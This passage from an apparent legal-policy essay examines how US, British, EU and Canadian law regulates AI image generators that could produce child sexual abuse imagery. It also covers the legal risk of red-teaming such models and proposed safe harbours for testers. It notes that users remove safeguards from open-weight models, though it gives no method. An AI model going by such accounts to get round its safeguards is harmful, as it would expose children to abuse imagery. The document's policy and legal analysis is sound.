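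Company rules make independent checks harder still. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", and SpaceXSI lets people bypass its safeguards only if they belong to an official red team or have written consent. These rules exclude people who would use "testing" as an excuse, but they also mean that a researcher usually needs a company's permission to check whether it keeps its promise.

### Models on the user's own computer

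Stability AI's policy applies to people who run its models on their own machines as well as to customers of its online services. The company says it may suspend a violator's access to its products, but a suspension doesn't disable a copy already downloaded. Stability AI could sue for breach of the licence if it learned what the person was doing, but it would rarely find out, because the requests and pictures never pass through its servers.

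Most of the measures that make up a refusal work only while people use the operator's service, where it can check requests, withhold results, ban accounts and report users. With an open-weight model, the user controls the software around the model and can alter the model itself. NAAG cites a Reuters report on researchers who found hundreds of open-source models whose safeguards had been explicitly removed. NAAG also points out that the CyberTipline depends on companies noticing material on their own servers, so a picture made at home produces no report unless it later appears on a company's platform. Investigators learned of Anderegg only because Meta reported pictures he had allegedly sent over Instagram.

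Cleaning the training data before release gives more lasting protection than a filter, because users cannot reverse it as easily as they can switch a filter off. Further training may still restore some of what the developer left out. Pfefferkorn notes that developers first released such models with few safety controls, and that people kept using versions of those early models after official releases added more controls. She concludes that nobody can thoroughly enforce the terms of use.

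Websites that host models can also refuse to distribute those built to make abuse images. This makes such models harder to find, but it does not remove copies that people already have. A refusal mandate would have the same limit, because a state can fine an operator but cannot make it delete models from other people's computers. Even if every large service refused every such request, the people most determined to make these images would still have older models, and the police would have to rely on the laws against making and sharing the images.

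### Why a developer may be unable to check

Developers normally look for weaknesses by red teaming, or attacking their own system as a hostile user would. A tester can find out whether a chatbot will explain how to build a weapon by asking it. But if a tester asks an image generator for a sexual picture of a child and the safeguards fail, the tester has produced a picture that may be illegal to make or possess. NAAG notes that the federal CSAM statutes have no exception for research or testing.

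OpenAI states that it is illegal to red team models with CSAM, "even simulated". This slightly overstates the law, because the 2002 decision still protects a picture of an invented child that is not obscene. But testers do not know before the model makes a picture whether it will be obscene or resemble a real child, and the model may have been trained on abuse images without their knowledge. Pfefferkorn describes knowing possession of photographic CSAM as close to a strict-liability offence, so good intentions would not help testers much, just as they did not help Dean Boland with his courtroom exhibits.

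The existing defences give testers little protection. Proof that no actual minor was used is no defence to a charge of producing obscenity. The defence for people who promptly destroy or report images covers only possession, and only of fewer than three images. In a test of 1,000 forbidden requests, a filter that misses 5 percent would let 50 images through.

No prosecutor appears to have charged a developer for honest testing, and most would see little reason to. But employees might still reasonably refuse to risk a felony conviction. They can safely do part of the testing, for example by disconnecting the image model and counting how many forbidden requests the text filter stops. Because that test produces no pictures, it cannot show what the model would generate when the filter fails, or whether the final check would catch it.

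This weakens the case for both strict liability and voluntary restraint. Minnesota's law can penalise a company for each picture its safeguards miss, even though federal law discourages the company from measuring how many get through.

### Proposals to protect testers

Pfefferkorn has urged Congress to protect companies that test in good faith. Drawing on a 2025 Stanford study she wrote with Shelby Grossman and Sunny Liu, NAAG warns that generators are easier to misuse if nobody tests them. It suggests a safe harbour modelled on the Justice Department's 2022 policy on computer hacking, under which federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. A similar policy for AI testing would be quick to adopt because it needs no vote in Congress. But it would not bind state prosecutors, and a later administration could withdraw it.

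In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that called for testing and safeguards to stop AI from producing CSAM, but an executive order cannot exempt anyone from a criminal statute. President Trump revoked Biden's order, and his own December 2025 order on AI does not mention such testing. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed an exemption for testers, while Britain has moved to give authorised testers a defence.

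OpenAI has supported New York's Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, a bill that it says would protect companies that work to detect, report and reduce AI-generated abuse material. In its 2026 blueprint, the company asks every state for a safe harbour that covers red teaming, and asks federal policymakers for "clear protections for good-faith image-based red teaming". The federal protections matter most because a New York law cannot stop a federal prosecution.

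The main objection is that offenders could claim to be testers. OpenAI's proposal would exclude negligent, reckless or unlawful conduct, but "good faith" is hard to judge after the fact. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring testers to register in advance, keep records and destroy the pictures promptly. It could also limit the protection to synthetic images and keep the ban on using real CSAM. Those conditions would shut out some independent researchers but would let the largest developers find out whether their safeguards work.

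### When does a request become an order?

An official who forces a company to refuse lawful pictures may violate the First Amendment even if no statute requires the refusal. In *Bantam Books* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission even though the commission had no power to ban books.

The Court returned to the problem in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting in Florida, Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, allegedly told executives at Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing the company's breaches of insurance law if it stopped insuring gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this conduct, if proven, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies to stop supporting it, but they may not use the state's power to coerce a company into suppressing it. Courts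 distinguish persuasion from coercion by considering the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned consequences.

By those tests, the attorneys general who wrote to xAI had real power, because they can sue and at least one was already investigating. Their letter also told the company to "comply with the law". But under *Vullo*, officials can still enforce valid laws, and Vullo herself was free to pursue genuine insurance violations. Attorneys general may therefore threaten to sue over explicit pictures of real children, which several appeals courts treat as unprotected. The letter is harder to defend where it also covers pictures of adults that no valid law forbids, because the company may feel unable to ignore any part of it.

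If an attorney general gives a speech urging every developer to adopt Anthropic's ban on sexualising fictional minors, that is persuasion, even if some companies comply to stay on good terms with the state. If the attorney general instead privately offers to drop an unrelated privacy investigation in return for a company adopting the ban, the offer closely resembles what Vullo allegedly told Lloyd's. A court would probably treat it as coercion, because the ban covers drawings and stories that the state could not outlaw. OpenAI's work with two attorneys general on its blueprint looks much more like the speech, since the company wrote the document and neither official attached a threat to it.

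A user would find such pressure hard to challenge. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a few weeks after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by people who blamed federal officials for social media companies' decisions to remove posts. The plaintiffs could not show that government pressure had caused the removals or was likely to cause more, because the companies had their own reasons to moderate and had begun before the officials contacted them. Developers also have their own reasons to refuse sexual images of minors, including protecting their reputations and avoiding lawsuits. If Stability AI's 2025 policy blocks the memoirist's panel, she would struggle to show that a letter officials sent to another company in 2026 caused the refusal.

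## How do countries without this constitutional limit regulate generators?

Britain, the European Union and Canada protect freedom of expression, but they let legislatures restrict it for a good enough reason. None of them requires proof of obscenity before the state can ban a realistic sexual picture of an invented child. All three have long punished people who make or share such pictures, and Britain and the EU have recently started to regulate the tools used to make them.

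| Law | Whom it binds | Does it cover invented children? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK picture offences (1978, 2009) | People who make, share or keep pictures | Yes | In force |
| UK offence for abuse-image generators (2026) | People and companies that make, supply or keep the tools | Yes | Not in force by late August 2026 |
| UK offence for nudification tools (2026) | Makers and suppliers | No | In force since June 29, 2026 |
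| EU directive (2011) | Users, through national laws | Yes, if realistic | In force, with a replacement proposed in 2024 |
| EU AI Act ban (2026) | Companies that put the systems on the market | Probably, if realistic | Applies since December 2, 2026 |
| Canada's Criminal Code | People who make, share or keep pictures | Yes, with exceptions for private works | In force |

### Pictures in British law

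In 1994 the UK Parliament extended the Protection of Children Act 1978 to "pseudo-photographs", which are images that look like photographs, however they are made. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* confirms that this includes AI images. Jurors decide whether a picture is indecent by ordinary standards of propriety. If it gives the impression of showing a child, the law treats it as showing one, so prosecutors don't have to prove that the child exists. In England and Wales, making or distributing an indecent picture of this kind carries up to 10 years in prison, and possessing one carries up to 5.

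English prosecutors could therefore charge a man like Anderegg with keeping his pictures at home. Gullon-Scott (2026) argues in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that a US ruling on AI abuse images could not stand in Britain.

The UK's Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers drawings, making it a crime to possess a "prohibited image" of a child, real or imaginary. The image must be pornographic, meaning that someone produced it solely or mainly for sexual arousal. It must also be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and it must show certain sexual acts or focus on the child's genitals. The offence resembles the *Miller* test, but it doesn't separately consider whether the image has serious value, and it covers possession at home.

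The memoirist who draws her own childhood abuse would probably not be convicted, because jurors consider the context of an image in a series when they decide whether it is pornographic, and her book was not made to arouse anyone. But if she used a generator to make the same panel look like a photograph, the 1978 Act would apply, which has no defence of artistic merit. British law protects artists much less when their pictures look real, whereas the US obscenity test applies to both kinds of picture.

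In practice artists depend partly on prosecutors' restraint. In 2007 police seized a Nan Goldin photograph of two young girls from a gallery in Gateshead, and prosecutors then decided it was not indecent. Less famous artists may not want to rely on prosecutors reaching the same decision about their work.

Parliament has since added an offence covering realistic pornography in which a performer is, or pretends to be, under 16, even if every performer is an adult. It took effect on November 6, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026). Films approved by the British film classification board are generally exempt. In 2002, the US Supreme Court struck down a similar ban on young-looking adult actors.

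Courts enforce the older offences. In 2014 Robul Hoque, from Middlesbrough, received a suspended sentence for possessing cartoon images. In 2024 a judge in Bolton sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years for crimes that included using AI software to turn photographs of real children into abuse images. US law also bans pictures like Nelson's, so Hoque's case better illustrates the difference between the two countries, because he had only drawings and kept them at home.

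### British rules for tools and services

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning any program, file or service made or adapted for use in creating indecent photographs, pseudo-photographs or prohibited images of children. The maximum sentence is five years. Company directors who consent to the offence are also guilty. The Scottish version leaves out drawings.

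The government wanted the offence to cover people who retrain ordinary models on abuse images or on pictures of one child. Its factsheet describes a web page that linked to models built to depict 128 named victims. The government also promises there that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The Act contains no such sentence, and a factsheet does not bind a court. But the promise is a fair reading of the text, because a developer who releases a general-purpose model has not ordinarily made it "for use for" creating abuse images.

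The offence therefore does not require an ordinary generator to refuse anything. The most similar American law is Wyoming's, on purpose-built systems. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers decide when the offence takes effect in England and Wales. They had not set a date by late August, though they brought other parts of the Act into force in November.

Britain's offence for nudification tools comes much closer to a refusal mandate. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making or supplying something for use in creating fake intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person would think that was its purpose, whatever the company says. A company has a defence if it proves it took "all reasonable steps" to stop people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown, so anyone who supplies a powerful photo editor now has a strong reason to build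 in refusals.

A British company that filters carefully but still misses a few pictures should escape conviction, so it has less reason to switch off a whole feature. But it must prove that it took all reasonable steps, which is a demanding standard. Minnesota's law makes no such allowance for a company's efforts.

The offence covering undressing tools takes its definition of a fake intimate image from an earlier offence about images of adults. It leaves images of children mainly to the generator offence, which was not yet in force, so Britain began regulating tools that undress adults before tools made to generate sexual images of children. Software that undresses adults can usually undress children too, so the gap matters less than it seems.

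A separate offence applies to users. Since February 6, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, it has been a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. British prosecutors therefore avoid the American question of whether typing a prompt counts as soliciting.

Little evidence exists yet of how the tool offence works. The Home Office published its police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), only in October. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has more experience with online services. In November 2025 it fined Itai Tech, which ran a nudification site, £50,000, though the fine was for failing to check visitors' ages. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026), Ofcom proposed tougher rules a year later on abuse material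 on online platforms, including AI-generated material, and platforms could face fines of up to 10 percent of global revenue.

Countries may need more enforcement just to keep up with the growth in AI-generated abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. It found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Because these figures count only what IWF analysts found, better searching could explain part of the rise, but it could hardly explain the jump from 13 to 3,443.

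### Permission to test

British developers have faced the same legal risk as American ones when they test their models. Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote to another peer that developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail" without testing. In a House of Lords debate that month, a speaker defended the government's plan as a way for companies to find their models' weaknesses and "design out harmful outputs" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

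The Act lets the Home Secretary authorise particular people to test whether a system can make prohibited material, and lets ministers create defences for them. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees and make it a crime to break the conditions. Requiring approval first answers the main American objection, that offenders would claim to be testers. But an independent researcher whom the government does not approve gets no protection.

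The power has been in force since June 29, but ministers must write regulations setting out the defences before it protects anyone. Until then, a British tester is in much the same position as an American one.

### The European Union

EU criminal law works through directives, which set goals that member states must meet in their own laws. The 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires them to punish people who make, share or acquire abuse material, which it defines to include "realistic images" of a child. Those national laws apply to users and distributors, but the directive does not regulate how companies build software.

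The directive lets each country exempt realistic images that a person makes and keeps solely for private use, provided there is no risk that they will spread. The exemption does not apply if the maker used pornographic material showing a real child. A prosecutor could argue that using a model trained on abuse images violates that condition, so the American dispute about training data could also arise in Europe, as a dispute over the condition's wording.

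Courts treat fiction unevenly. In 2012 Sweden's Supreme Court acquitted a manga translator who had kept sexual drawings of children, mainly because nobody could mistake the drawings for real children. But the European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings bind Britain and every EU state, gave little weight to art when it rejected a complaint from Ulla Karttunen in 2011. She had exhibited abuse images from the internet to criticise how easily people could find them, and Finnish courts had convicted her without imposing a penalty.

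In February 2024 the European Commission proposed a rewritten directive that would state more clearly that AI images count as child sexual abuse material. In June 2025 the European Parliament asked for an explicit ban on AI systems designed or adapted mainly for child abuse crimes, similar to Britain's generator offence. Even if the EU agrees on a final text soon, member states will need time to write it into national law.

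Europol said that a lack of national laws on AI-generated abuse images made one investigation exceptionally difficult. In that operation, announced in February 2025, officers arrested 25 people linked to a Danish man who allegedly sold access to such images. The arrests still covered 19 countries, so many states were willing to act.

The EU has moved faster against the tools themselves. Its AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and bans a few uses. In July 2026, legislators added to those bans through an amendment, Regulation 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment bans AI systems that generate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The new bans apply from December 2, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on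 AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*).

These bans apply to any company that puts such systems on the EU market, wherever it is based. The highest fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. The AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so their conduct is left to member states' criminal laws. It also exempts many open-source systems, but not those covered by a ban.

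A dedicated nudification app is plainly illegal under these rules. Michael McNamara, who helped negotiate the amendment, called it "an outright ban" in a European Parliament statement. A general-purpose generator is harder to judge, because any such system might produce a banned picture if its safeguards fail. If regulators count every failure as a breach, they will recreate Minnesota's strict liability on a much larger scale. If they accept reasonable safeguards, the EU rule will work more like Britain's. In early December the bans were only days old and regulators had not yet enforced them, so it was unclear which approach they would take.

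Regulators must also decide how the ban applies to invented children. If they use the 2011 directive's definition, generators will have to refuse to make realistic sexual images of these children. That kind of mandate would face the greatest difficulty in an American court.

### Canada's answer, a year before the American one

Canada's Supreme Court considered most of the same arguments in *R. v. Sharpe* (2001). Police had charged John Robin Sharpe with possessing photographs and stories about sex with boys, and two lower courts had ruled that the ban on possession violated freedom of expression. The Criminal Code covered any visual representation of a person who "is or is depicted as being" under 18. The Supreme Court read "person" to include imaginary people, so the ban covered drawings as well as photographs.

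All nine justices upheld the ban, though six added exceptions. Canada's Charter of Rights lets a government limit expression if it can justify the limit as reasonable in a free and democratic society. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin accepted that the material might encourage offenders, that abusers used it to groom children, and that a ban on possession helped the police. The scientific evidence was disputed, but she required only a "reasoned apprehension of harm".

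In 2002, Justice Kennedy considered similar predictions but required a much more direct connection between the images and a crime. The two courts disagreed less about the facts than about which side should lose when the facts are uncertain. Because the research is still inconclusive, the outcome depends on how a court answers that question.

McLachlin worried, as Kennedy later did, that the law would cover harmless works, so her majority read two exceptions into the statute. One protects written or visual works that a person creates alone and keeps strictly for private use, such as a teenager's diary or sketches. The other protects private recordings that a person made or appears in, if the sexual activity shown is lawful. Both exceptions apply to making the material as well as possessing it.

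Canadian law is more generous than American law on this point. *Stanley* may protect an American who keeps an obscene drawing at home, but no court has confirmed that it also protects making one there. If the drawing is not obscene, however, an American may also sell it or post it online, while a Canadian loses the exception as soon as he shows it to someone else.

The exception for private works is hard to apply to AI-generated images. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a laptop could argue that he created the picture alone, although other people built the model and made the pictures it was trained on. Someone who uses an online generator has a weaker argument, because the operator's computers make the picture and may keep a copy.

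The court also read the Code's artistic merit defence broadly. At a second trial in 2002, a judge convicted Sharpe over the photographs but acquitted him over his stories because they had some artistic merit. Parliament narrowed the defence in 2005. An artist now needs a legitimate purpose, and the work must not pose an undue risk of harm to children.

Canadian courts have applied these laws to AI. In 2023 a Quebec judge sentenced Steven Larouche to more than three years in prison for using AI to swap faces in abuse videos, in addition to a sentence for possessing a large collection of CSAM. His videos used real children, so the case does not show how the law treats invented children. The Criminal Code covers anyone who makes or distributes the material, which could include a company, but Canada does not appear to have an offence aimed at generators.

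### Do foreign rules change what Americans can make?

A company that sells the same generator worldwide can follow the strictest country's rules everywhere or adjust the product by location. The choice depends partly on how the company restricts the generator. An operator can check a user's location before accepting a request, so a filter can be stricter in Paris than in Chicago. Removing abuse images or pornography from the training data changes the model for every user. A developer of an open-weight model has even less control, because people can copy the model across borders.

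After the Grok scandal, X blocked bikini edits worldwide but made its promise about newly generated pictures depend on local law. Several governments, including American ones, were pressing the company at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the worldwide block was due to foreign law.

Companies can also withhold a model from a market. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU the versions of its Llama 3.2 models that could read images, citing uncertainty about regulation. A developer that thinks the new EU bans are too risky could do the same without changing what it offers Americans.

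The largest developers had little to change in their rules on sexual pictures of minors, because their policies already forbid more than British or EU law does. Foreign fines could matter more to companies with weaker safeguards, such as the smaller firms that sell photo-editing and nudification apps, if enough of their customers are in Europe.

The First Amendment binds neither private companies nor foreign governments, so it does not stop a company from following a foreign law in the United States. US officials may still object. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, warned large technology companies that censoring Americans to satisfy foreign governments might violate US consumer-protection law. He probably did not have sexual images of children in mind, but his warning gives companies a reason to present a worldwide refusal to generate them as their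 own decision.

Britain's testing rules could eventually help Americans more than its bans do. If ministers finish the regulations, an authorised team in Britain could find the requests that get past a model's safeguards, and the developer could fix the model for users everywhere. The team would have to keep the test images in Britain, because British authorisation is no defence in an American court.
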